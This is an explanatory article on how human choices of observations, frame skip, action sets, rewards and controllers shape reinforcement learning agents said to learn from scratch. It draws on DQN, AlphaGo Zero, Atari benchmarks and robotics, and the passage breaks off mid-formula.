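# Human design choices in reinforcement learning systems said to learn from scratch

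## What it means to say a system learned from scratch

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its own settings to get higher scores. Nobody needs to show it a correct answer. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go and video games and control robots, and more recently they have applied it to language models. Some of these programs are said to have learned "from scratch", meaning with no human examples to copy and no knowledge of the task. Even then, people decided what each program would see, which actions it could take and what would count as success. A reader who has some vocabulary and a way of sorting these decisions can check how far they explain the result.

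### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The *agent* is the part of the system that learns and chooses actions. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including any software between the agent and the game or simulator. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (some data about the current situation), picks one action from its *action set*, and gets a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end.

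In the old Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on Breakout and 48 other Atari games, with a new network for each game. The environment was an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console, plus the code that the researchers wrapped around it. The observation was a shrunken grey picture of the last few screens, and the actions were joystick signals. The reward came from the change in score, so the program was rewarded for breaking a brick but not for moving the paddle. During training, an episode ended whenever the ball got past the paddle and the player lost a life.

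DQN also needed a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The researchers set it to 0.99, so a reward n steps away was multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. DQN chose about fifteen actions a second, so breaking a brick in Breakout four and a half seconds later counted about half as much as breaking it immediately.

The learning went as follows. At the start the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, were random, and so was every action. Over the first million frames the researchers lowered the share of random actions to one in ten. For each possible action the network produced an estimate, Q, of the discounted reward to come. The program stored the steps it took, drew batches of 32 stored steps at random, and nudged its estimates towards

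r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed the action, γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the estimate for the best action a′ available in the next situation s′. This went on for about 38 days' worth of game time. In Breakout the agent ended up digging a tunnel at the side of the wall and sending the ball through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and broke many of them without further help. Its estimate of future reward was about 17 while it worked on the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 when it was about to break through, and passed 23 once the ball was behind the wall. Nobody had programmed the tunnel. Results like this are why people reach for the phrase "from scratch", and any fair account of the design choices has to leave room for them.

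Theorists describe the same set-up as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it as a list of five things, ⟨X, A, ρ₀, R, P⟩:

- X, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of actions;
- ρ₀, the probabilities of the different starting states;
- R, the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action;
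- P, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state.

A policy π assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Its value is the expected sum R(x₀, a₀) + γR(x₁, a₁) + γ²R(x₂, a₂) + …, where γ is the discount factor, and the agent tries to find the policy with the highest value. Castro treats γ as a property of the agent, while many other researchers include it in the definition of the problem. The same algorithm can produce different "optimal" policies with two different discount factors, and Castro notes that it is then unclear which policy is better.

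Castro argues that it is too simple to treat Breakout's screens as the states, its joystick positions as the actions and the emulator as the transition function, because the software between agent and emulator has options that alter every entry in the list. One still picture of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving, so a screen is only an observation of a state that the agent never receives in full. An engineer has to write the five entries that a theorist can take as given, and each one can introduce knowledge of the task.

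### The wording of the claims

Mnih and colleagues describe DQN in their abstract as "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs", and later say it had "only very minimal prior knowledge". They say part of this knowledge was that the inputs were images, which is why they chose a convolutional network, a design suited to images. The rest was the game's score, the number of available actions (though not what each one did) and the number of lives left.

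The abstract omits the life count. A person playing Breakout can also see the number of lives on the screen, but DQN's training code used it to decide when an episode was over. The list in the methods section describes the score as supplied "with no modification", yet the same section reports that the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. All of this is in print within a page or so, but a reader who stops at the abstract will get an incomplete list of what the system was given.

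The word "minimal" in the DQN claim is more reasonable as a comparison with earlier systems. Some earlier Atari programs relied on hand-designed visual features, which DQN did not use. DQN also used the same architecture and hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm fixed before training) for all 49 games, and it beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them.

Two years later DeepMind made a stronger claim for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself (self-play), and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The claim is in the title of the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*,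 and the abstract describes the program as starting "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. The abstract also has a more careful wording, "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules", which makes a large exception for the rules of the game.

David Silver and Richard Sutton later made a broader forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect a new generation of agents to become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", in contrast to language models that learn from huge amounts of human writing. "Predominantly" is a much weaker claim than "tabula rasa". An agent could begin as a language model trained on human text and still fit the description if most of its later learning came from its own trials. The phrase also doesn't specify who builds the environments where agents gain this experience.

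### Three meanings of "from scratch"

These claims run together three statements that can be true or false separately.

In one sense, a system learned from scratch if its training began from random weights. This concerns only the network, and anyone with the code can check it. DQN and AlphaGo Zero both meet this definition.

Learning from scratch can also mean that the system trained without any records of people doing the task. DQN and AlphaGo Zero meet this definition too, unlike the earlier versions of AlphaGo.

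The most ambitious meaning of "learned from scratch" is that the system started with no knowledge of the domain. No system could literally meet this standard, because somebody has to specify at least a reward. On a looser reading, systems meet it to different degrees, but the degree is hard to check because domain knowledge may be built into the observations, the action set, the reward, the network architecture or an attached search procedure.

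A system can start with random weights and no human examples and still have most of the solution built in. Suppose an engineer replaces the Breakout screen with one number, the horizontal distance between ball and paddle, and rewards the network whenever that number is close to zero. A network that started with random weights and never saw a human game would soon learn to keep the paddle under the ball, and its makers could truthfully say that it had taught itself. But the engineer had already worked out that the way to survive in Breakout is to stay under the ball, and had removed everything irrelevant to this from the input.

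Silver and colleagues, the AlphaGo Zero team, describe NeuroGo, an earlier program that also learned from games against itself, but whose network was laid out around Go concepts such as territory and "eyes" (enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive). They also note that self-play programs for chess, checkers and backgammon used input features that people had designed. So the team did not consider the absence of human games enough to say a program learned from scratch, at least when they assessed other people's programs.

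"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports that AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so the program did not literally learn from scratch. Its search used the rules to work out which positions would follow from each candidate move. DQN, which played Atari games, was given no such rules and had to learn the consequences of its actions from play. On this point DQN started with less than AlphaGo Zero did, although the AlphaGo Zero paper has the bolder title.

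Critics have used the phrase just as loosely. *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 essay by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, defines learning from scratch as starting with knowledge only of which actions are possible. It counts AlphaGo Zero as an example, though it notes that the program also had the rules. Kurenkov objects that starting from nothing is wasteful, since a person would ask how a game works before playing thousands of rounds. He takes for granted that the system did start from nothing, which is a separate question that should be settled first.

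### Two ways to sort the choices

"Domain knowledge" is a vague term, but Silver and colleagues define it practically as whatever "would need to be replaced" before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. They publish a short list of what this covers in their program, beginning with the rules. By the same test, a *task-specific choice* is one that someone would have to change before the system could learn a different task.

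Whether a design choice is general depends on which other tasks one has in mind. Silver and colleagues restrict the comparison to games in which players take turns. Moving DQN from Breakout to another Atari game changes very little. The network needs between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game's actions, and the score comes from a different program. Moving from Breakout to a robot that folds laundry changes nearly everything, since there is no score to read, no joystick and no life count. Because a choice can suit all Atari games and still be specific to Atari, a claim of generality means little unless its author names the range of tasks.

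The word "need" is also imprecise. A system using a learning rate that suits Breakout may run without error on another task but play poorly. The replacement test works well for parts that would fail on a new task, such as the rules of Go, but less well for settings that would only reduce performance.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, make a different distinction, between modelling a robotics task and shaping it. To model the unloading of a dishwasher, engineers put a robot and several loaded dishwashers into a simulator and define success. They could in principle start training at once, but the robot would so rarely succeed by accident that it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. The engineers therefore *shape* the environment, changing it to make the task easier to learn. They may add rewards for partial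 progress, simplify the actions, remove distracting data from the observation, start episodes in helpful positions or end hopeless ones early.

Park and colleagues write shaping as a function f that turns a reference environment E_ref into a shaped one, f(E_ref). The agent trains in the shaped version. The engineers then test the trained policy, π*, in a separate environment that they have not shaped, revise f, and train again. The whole process amounts to

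choose f to maximise J(π*; E_test), where π* is the best policy for f(E_ref)

with J standing for performance. There are two searches here, one inside the other. The algorithm searches for a policy, and people search for an environment in which the algorithm will find a good one. A report that describes only the final environment leaves the human search out, and Park and colleagues complain that many papers do exactly this.

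In Breakout, the emulator and its score belong to the model of the task. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and ending an episode at each lost life are shaping. DQN used both only in training and was tested on the unmodified games, much as Park and colleagues would want. The line between the task model and shaping is harder to draw for a dishwasher, which has no built-in score. Someone has to define success, and a more detailed definition gives the learner more help.

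An auditor needs both distinctions because a choice can be task-specific without being shaping, or the reverse. The rules of Go are specific to Go, but they are part of the model. DQN's reward clipping is shaping, but the same clipping was used for all 49 games. The choices that most weaken a from-scratch claim are both shaping and task-specific, like the one-number version of Breakout, because a person has studied that particular task and made it easier.

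The underlying complaint is older than deep learning. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that proposed mathematical concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP, guided by many rules of thumb. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat argued that these changes produced good mathematics so often only because LISP and mathematics are deeply related, although the rules of thumb had seemed to be the source of AM's success. For instance, a few lines of LISP that check whether two lists are equally long already express the equality of two numbers. When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to the rules of thumb themselves, where no such relation held, the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in a program's discoveries, and gave the choice of representation a crucial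 role. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in a 1987 online post that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks extended the complaint to classical AI in general, writing that researchers did the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search" (quoted in the review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*).

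An audit of a modern system can examine the design choices in the order they reach the agent. Observations come first, because a policy cannot depend on data that the agent never receives. The action set follows, then the reward, then the points at which episodes begin and end. Tuning comes after these, because the people who tune a system compare finished runs and decide which version of every other choice to keep. Measurement comes last, because auditors must identify a choice before they can remove it and train the system again to learn what it contributed.

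## What the agent sees and how often it acts

Mnih and colleagues put the Atari emulator's screen output through four processing steps before it reached the DQN network, and they also set how often the agent could see the screen and act. Each step has an ordinary engineering reason, but most also required some knowledge of Atari games.

### From the Atari screen to the network

The emulator produces 60 colour pictures (frames) a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so one frame contains 100,800 numbers.

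The first step deals with flicker. The Atari console can display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. Any single frame is then missing some of the objects. DQN's code therefore compares each frame with the one before it and keeps the larger colour value for every pixel. Whoever adds this step has to know how the console's graphics hardware works. The step also suits bright objects on dark backgrounds. A dark object flickering against a bright background would vanish, because the larger value would always be the background's.

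Next the code converts each colour image to brightness alone, which cuts the data to a third. The usual formula is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue. A pure red of strength 255 and a pure green of strength 130 both become 76, so a red object and a green one can look the same. The step is safe only if players rarely need colour alone to tell things apart, and a designer has to know the games to judge that.

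The third step shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels to save computation, leaving 7,056 numbers, about a fourteenth of the original. The engineer has to check that small objects like balls and bullets are still visible. The first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), describes shrinking the picture to 110 by 84 and then cropping it to a square that "roughly captures the playing area", because the software for the graphics processor accepted only square inputs. Someone had to decide which strip of the screen to discard. The 2015 version avoided that decision by squeezing the whole screen into the square.

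Finally, the code stacks the four most recent processed frames into one observation of 28,224 numbers.

Researchers still use this pipeline. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the same steps with the same sizes for agents that play some of the hardest Atari games.

### Why one frame is not enough

Like a single frame of Breakout, a single frame of Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A network that received only one frame of Pong would give the same estimates whether the ball was moving towards the agent's paddle or away from it.

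DQN's estimates of each action's value depended on the ball's movement. Mnih and colleagues plotted these estimates during one rally. While the ball was on its way to the agent's paddle, every action had an estimated value of about 0.7. When the paddle had to start moving up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because going down would have lost the point.

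Two frames are enough to recover velocity. If the ball is at position x₁ in one frame and x₂ in another t seconds later, its velocity is (x₂ − x₁)/t, and a third frame shows whether the velocity is changing. DQN's network had to learn to compare frames, because its designers did not program this subtraction. But they built the network a fixed-length memory by stacking four frames as its input and including nothing older. Mnih and colleagues report that three or five frames also work. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that four observations, each taken four frames apart, cover a history of 16 frames, which is about a quarter of a second of play.

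A stack of four frames happens to suit Atari. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), Hausknecht and Stone looked for Atari games in which the player needed information missing from the last four frames, and could not identify any. But *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* later added a fifth frame in one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring rooms and collecting treasure. The extra frame is the one at which the agent last received a reward, so it tells the agent about something that may have happened long before. This choice is task-specific, since someone worked out what a player of this game ought to remember.

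The learned alternative is a *recurrent network*, which carries internal numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them. Hausknecht and Stone gave such a network one frame at a time and tested it on Flickering Pong, a version of Pong in which the whole screen intermittently disappears. Its convolutional layers, which process the image, could not detect velocity from a single frame, so the recurrent layer had to compute it across frames. They found that some units in that layer responded when the agent missed the ball, or when the ball bounced off a paddle or a wall. They also trained an ordinary DQN on a stack of ten frames, which gave it access to the same history, and concluded that designers can choose either method.

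An agent with a recurrent network has a stronger claim to learning from scratch, since it has to learn what to remember. Most Atari researchers have had little reason to use one. In a 2025 talk, John Carmack, the games programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, called frame stacks "unfortunately effective" on Atari because their success makes research on learned memory less appealing.

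### Frame skip and its arithmetic

DQN processed the screen and chose an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeated that action on the frames in between. Mnih and colleagues did this because running the emulator for one frame takes much less computation than running the network. The agent could therefore play about four times as many games in nearly the same computing time.

But frame skip also changes how far ahead the agent looks. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With DQN's γ of 0.99 the sum is 100, so the agent has an *effective horizon* of about 100 decisions. How much game time this covers depends on the skip:

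| Frames per decision | Decisions per second | Game time covered by 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.7 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7 seconds |
| 16 | 3.75 | 26.7 seconds |

If a shot hits its target three seconds after the agent fires and the discount factor is 0.99, a skip of 4 means the reward arrives 45 decisions later and keeps 64% of its value. Without skipping, it arrives 180 decisions later and keeps 16%. A reader who compares two papers by their hyperparameter tables could easily miss this difference, because the discount factor is the same in both.

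Without skipping, an engineer can restore the longer horizon by raising the discount factor to about 0.9975, the fourth root of 0.99, but skipping has other effects. Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), written for Carmack's talk, report that games like Breakout benefit from 60 decisions a second, but that agents learn worse at that rate even with an adjusted discount. Carmack attributes this to the small *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives. Pushing the joystick the wrong way for a sixtieth of a second hardly matters, so the network has to detect a tiny difference among noisy estimates. Holding the wrong direction for four frames makes the difference larger and easier to learn.

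Skipping frames also helps an agent that is still acting at random. If a paddle moves one unit left or right per frame, choosing independently at random each time, it will typically be about √T units from its starting point after T frames. If each random choice lasts four frames, the paddle makes T/4 moves of four units each, so the typical distance is 4 × √(T/4), or 2√T. The agent wanders twice as far and sees more of the game, even though nobody has told it where to go.

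The best frame skip varies widely between games. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, trained agents on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames. Agents did best on Seaquest with a skip of 180, or one decision every three seconds. They did best on Space Invaders and Beam Rider with a skip of 60, and on Q*bert with 20. Pong and Breakout required precise paddle positioning, so agents did best on them with no skipping. Agents with a skip of 180 always scored zero in Breakout.

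Braylan and colleagues suggest several reasons why long skips help. The agent has fewer decisions to learn, so it can more easily connect an action with a distant result. Holding each action for longer also produces more varied behaviour. A long skip can also avoid a problem in Space Invaders, where lasers are invisible on every fourth frame.

Their results don't give the right skip for DQN, because their experiment differed from it in several ways. They used neuroevolution, which improves networks by selection and mutation, and gave the networks object positions instead of pixels. They also scored each run by the best single episode so far, which may favour settings that produce varied behaviour. But the results do show that an engineer who picks a skip for one game can supply useful knowledge about how fast that game has to be played. Mnih and colleagues avoided tuning the skip to each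 game by using 4 on all 49 games. That value still suits Atari in particular, and a designer would have to reconsider it for a chess program or a thermostat.

### How such settings go unnoticed

Even the word "skip" is ambiguous. Braylan and colleagues count only the extra frames, so a skip of 0 means a decision on every frame, and what Mnih and colleagues call 4 would be 3. The phrase "most recent frames" in the DQN paper has a similar problem. It could mean four consecutive video frames, which cover a fifteenth of a second, or the last four frames on which the agent acted, as in the pipeline that Fujimoto and colleagues describe. The blogger danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, described being confused each time he read DeepMind's explanations of these steps, and wrote the post to clear the matter up. A year later Machado,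 Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed that researchers' ways of evaluating Atari agents had become very diverse. (The Arcade Learning Environment is the standard Atari emulator package for this research.)

Frame skipping can also happen in two places at once. Some versions of the Atari environment return every frame, and a *wrapper*, a piece of code between the environment and the agent, does the skipping. Version 5 skips four frames by default. If a researcher adds the usual wrapper to version 5, the wrapper repeats each action four times and the environment runs each repeat for four frames, so the agent acts once every 16 frames. No error message appears, because the observations still have the right size.

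This happened in Pham, Vaze and Chin's *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, first posted in March 2026. Their method adds a bonus to the reward for actions that were common in the agent's best episodes. The abstract reports a median score of 148.4% on 49 Atari games after 10 million steps, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. It describes this as a fifth as many decisions as earlier systems had. A note in the set-up section explains that the two skips combined to make 16, so 10 million steps used 160 million frames of play. The earlier systems made 50 million decisions with a skip of 4, which used 200 million frames, so the new agent had four-fifths as much game time as they did.

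Pham and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing this and for saying that the comparison does not show matched efficiency. Without such a note, a paper with the same doubled skip would look like an ordinary Atari result. They also ran a fairer test on ten games, in which their method and PPO, the widely used algorithm they had built it on, used the same network and the same skip. The new method beat PPO by an average of 4 percentage points, with individual runs ranging from 43 points worse to 51 points better. The headline comparison with earlier systems suggests a much larger improvement.

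### What people see that the agent does not

Mnih and colleagues describe DQN as "privy only to the inputs a human player would have". In one respect, this understates DQN's disadvantage. A person gets far more information from the same picture, because game artists draw keys, ladders and spikes for players who already know what these things do.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it in several ways without changing its rules or layout. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

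| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures replaced the objects (a ladder looked like fire) | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| Textures in empty space hid which parts one could stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
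| All of these kinds of visual knowledge became useless | 20 minutes |

In the last version the players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and their paths looked almost random.

Dubey and colleagues then tested a learning agent on a simpler game, because the full one was too hard for it. Its algorithm added a reward for curiosity. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what one could stand on made no significant difference to the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of these things. This supports the claim that such an agent learns from scratch, and helps explain why people learn so much faster. In an earlier comparison on a similar game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million.

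But the agent needed nearly twice as many steps in the version where things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so treats similar-looking patches similarly wherever they appear. The designers had built in one of the assumptions that people use when they chose this type of network. The averages cover only the runs in which the agent succeeded, so they may miss versions that made it fail more often.

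In *Human-level but not human-like*, the same group (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues) tested a deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a static game, in which nothing moves except the player. The agent solved the game faster when given only its own location than when given the pixels. People showed a related pattern, finishing a game that displayed only their own position much faster than one whose pictures they couldn't interpret using their visual knowledge.

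Dubey and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent without visual knowledge is sometimes better off without vision. Location should also help for a simpler reason. In a static game the player's position is nearly all that changes, so a few numbers describe the situation, whereas an agent given pixels first has to discover which of the thousands of values matter. An engineer who supplies the location has solved that part of the problem for the agent, as has one who reduces Breakout to the distance between ball and paddle. The engineer also has to know that the game is static, because location alone would not show where moving enemies are. Designers of robot systems make the same kind of choice when they supply joint angles and object positions instead of camera images.

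### Replacing the emulator with a camera and a joystick

In every arrangement so far, the emulator also pauses while the network calculates, then carries out the chosen action at once and returns a perfect picture. This convenience, which lists of inputs rarely include, makes even a fast game like Pong turn-based.

Keen Technologies removed this convenience by building a robot that plays Atari. In the version that Carmack presented in 2025, a camera watched the screen of a real console, motors moved the joystick, and a laptop ran the learning agent while the game carried on. Several things stopped working:

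- Many of the newest and best-scoring algorithms fell apart when actions took effect late. They learn to predict what follows an action, and they assume that the result comes immediately. Some were also far too slow to keep up with the game.
- Reading the score from the camera picture turned out to be the hardest part of the project. The team dropped some games, including Berzerk, because the score was not always visible or kept moving.
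- An agent could learn with the camera in a fixed position, but it could not transfer what it had learned to another set-up unless something marked where the screen was.
- Motors and joysticks wore out.

Older algorithms that estimate the value of each action coped better with the delay. Their scores fell quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Carmack's notes give no figures for these results, but they suggest an easy way to check them, since a few lines of code can add a delay to most simulated environments. According to the notes, engineers could recover much of the lost performance by telling the newer algorithms exactly how long the delay is, but Carmack objects that this avoids the problem. In an audit, the length of the delay would count as one more piece of human knowledge about the environment.

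On the finished platform described in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), the joystick reached its new position about 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared on the screen. This delay is similar to a human reaction time, and it excludes the time a network needs to choose an action. The game advances about ten frames during this delay, and an agent that makes 15 decisions a second will have made two more before the first one takes effect.

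The right move now depends partly on commands that are already on their way to the joystick, so Javed and colleagues gave the network a summary of its recent actions, which DQN's network never received. They also replaced DQN's stack of frames with a running average of colour pictures, in which each new picture counts for one eighth and older ones gradually fade. A moving ball leaves a trail in this average that shows its direction. The average reaches back about eight camera frames, or a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, almost exactly as long as DQN's stack. Their discount factor was 0.99, like DQN's, but they applied it to each camera frame, so the effective horizon was only about 3.3 seconds.

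The agent learned all six games the team tried, with five and a half hours of play on each and the same hyperparameters for all. People still did much of the work. A small computer ran the games in place of the console and displayed printed-style markers around the picture. The software used four of these to locate the screen and read the reward from others, which avoided the trouble with reading scores. The team also fixed the camera's focus and exposure and set the motor position for each joystick direction by hand.

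Javed and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a second, identical robot. Performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but consistently missed the ball by a small margin, so the policy had evidently come to depend on the first robot's exact timing. When the team let the agent keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, its scores improved.

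## Which actions the agent is allowed

An action set limits what an agent can do and affects how soon it finds a reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it can learn only from rewards it reaches by chance. Suppose a game gives its first reward after five particular actions in a row. An agent choosing evenly among 18 actions has a 1 in 1,889,568 (18⁵) chance of producing that sequence. With 6 actions, the chance is 1 in 7,776. At DQN's fifteen decisions a second, each attempt takes a third of a second. An agent making one attempt after another would therefore need about a week on average with 18 actions and about 43 minutes with 6. If the designer has removed one of the five actions, the agent will never find the reward.

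### Joystick events in Atari games

The Atari joystick has nine positions, the centre and eight directions, and the player can hold each one with or without pressing the fire button. These 18 combinations are the full action set of the Arcade Learning Environment. Castro explains that most software libraries give the agent a "minimal" set by default, which leaves out actions that are redundant in the game. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the joystick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect, and the minimal set has 8 actions. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) lists the sizes for 60 games. Freeway has 3 actions, Breakout 4, Pong 6 and Ms. Pac-Man 9, while half of the games keep all 18.

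The minimal set gives the agent some information about each game, such as that up and down do nothing in Breakout, but this helps less than the arithmetic above suggests. If the 18 events fall into six groups of three, and the events in each group do the same thing, a random choice among the 18 has the right effect 3 times in 18. This is the same 1 in 6 chance as with the minimal set, so the agent is just as likely to stumble on the five-step sequence. An agent like DQN still has more to learn with the full set, because its network estimates a separate value for each of the 18 events. Removing actions greatly reduces exploration when those actions do something different from the rest.

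People originally played Pong and Breakout with a dial, which could move the paddle by any amount. The Arcade Learning Environment replaces the dial with left, right and stay, and each move left or right shifts the paddle by a distance fixed in the code. Each of these three options can be used with or without the fire button, which gives Pong six actions. The agent doesn't have to learn how far to turn a dial, but it can't make small adjustments. Castro points out that such changes can make a game easier or harder than its designers intended.

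Farebrother and Castro built CALE, a version of the benchmark with continuous actions. The agent outputs three numbers: how far to tilt the joystick, in which direction, and how hard to press fire. The software converts these into one of the same 18 events, so the games are unchanged. The conversion depends on a threshold, which they set at 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would make the diagonals impossible, because a joystick pushed fully into a corner moves only about 0.71 along each axis. The minimal sets are not available in this version.

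Farebrother and Castro trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm widely used for continuous control, on these games. It scored 0.4 overall, where 1 is human level, far below DQN's score on the ordinary version. It beat DQN in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, roughly matched it in Pong and did worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. The loss of the minimal sets does not seem to explain this pattern, since Bowling, Pong and Space Invaders all have minimal sets of six actions. The researchers think SAC most likely scored lower overall because nobody had tuned it for CALE, whereas others had tuned DQN for Atari. They also noticed that their agent tended to move right. SAC starts with each output in the middle of its range, which for direction is "right". So even an untrained policy can be biased towards certain actions because of how someone numbered them.

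### Removing, merging and masking

Modern games have far more controls than an Atari joystick. The research version of the shooting game Doom offers 38 buttons and 5 continuous controls, such as mouse movement. The winners of the two tracks of a Doom competition cut these to 6 and 256 actions. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected such examples and tested the common changes to action sets, mostly with the algorithm PPO.

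The effect of removing actions varied widely between games. In six Atari games, Kanervisto and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the minimal and full sets, although Castro reports larger effects for DQN. In Enduro, a racing game, agents did better with all 18 actions than with the minimal set, even though the extra actions did nothing new. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game with randomly generated levels, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly. An agent that chooses forward and backward at random mostly jitters in place. In the harder Doom scenarios, agents with more actions did better. Removing an action can speed up early learning but also lower the best score the agent can reach.

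Algorithms such as DQN choose one action from a list, so designers merge buttons by listing each combination as a single action. Three buttons that can each be up or down become eight actions. All 38 Doom buttons would become about 275 billion, so designers who merge buttons usually discard most of the buttons too. Kanervisto and colleagues found no significant difference in Doom or Obstacle Tower between agents that chose from a merged list and agents that chose separately for each button. But agents that could press only one button at a time could not reliably solve even the easiest Doom task.

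Turning continuous controls into discrete ones made the clearest difference in Doom. Agents with continuous mouse control failed to learn in all but the simplest scenario, whereas agents with "turn left" and "turn right" buttons could learn. The designer must then choose how far each press turns the player. If each turn is too large, the agent cannot aim, and if it is too small, the agent needs many more steps to face an enemy. The poor results with mouse control may be partly due to the software used. In a simple goal-reaching test, agents with continuous control learned slowest with one software library, but with another they did better than agents using some of the discrete schemes.

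*Masking* removes actions only while they are unavailable. The code sets their probability to zero and divides the probability they had among the available actions. The strategy game StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, many with a choice of unit or screen location, and most are unavailable at any moment. If 5 of 500 commands were available, an untrained agent without a mask would choose an unavailable one 99% of the time. Kanervisto and colleagues tested masking on four small StarCraft II tasks. It was crucial for learning to build soldiers and helped considerably with gathering minerals and gas, but it made no difference in two simpler tasks that involved moving and fighting.

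They then removed every command not needed to play each task well. On the same two economic tasks, scores improved even at the start of training, when the policy was still random. The agent had not learned anything yet, so that part of the improvement came entirely from the people who chose the commands. The shorter list is a clearer case of shaping than a mask. Both give the agent information, but the rules of the game determine what a mask contains, while the list depends on someone's judgement of what good play requires.

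Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and, if the agent learns, add others back to improve performance. This trial and error is part of the human search over environments that Park and colleagues describe.

### Torques, target positions and what the controller already does

A robot's motors ultimately produce *torques*, or turning forces, at its joints. The most direct action set is therefore one torque per joint, which Park and colleagues call the unshaped action space. Most robot learning systems instead let the agent choose a target angle for each joint. A *proportional-derivative (PD) controller*, a formula that engineers used long before deep learning, then works out the torque:

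τ = k_p(q̂ − q) − k_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q̂ is the target angle, q is the current angle and q̇ is how fast the current angle is changing. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring with stiffness k_p. The second term resists movement like a shock absorber, and k_d sets its strength. Engineers choose both constants, called *gains*.

Park and colleagues' printed code for a simulated robot hand sets k_p to 3 and k_d to 0.1. If a finger joint is at rest 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target, the torque is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the joint is already moving towards the target at 2 radians a second, the code subtracts 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which reduces the torque to 0.4, so the finger slows as it arrives. The code also keeps every target within the joint's limits and averages it with earlier targets to smooth the motion. An agent that controls torques directly would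 have to learn to slow the finger, stay within the joint's limits and move smoothly.

For standing, the controller can do even more. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, sets the targets for the robot's 53 joints to

q̂ = q₀ + 0.5a

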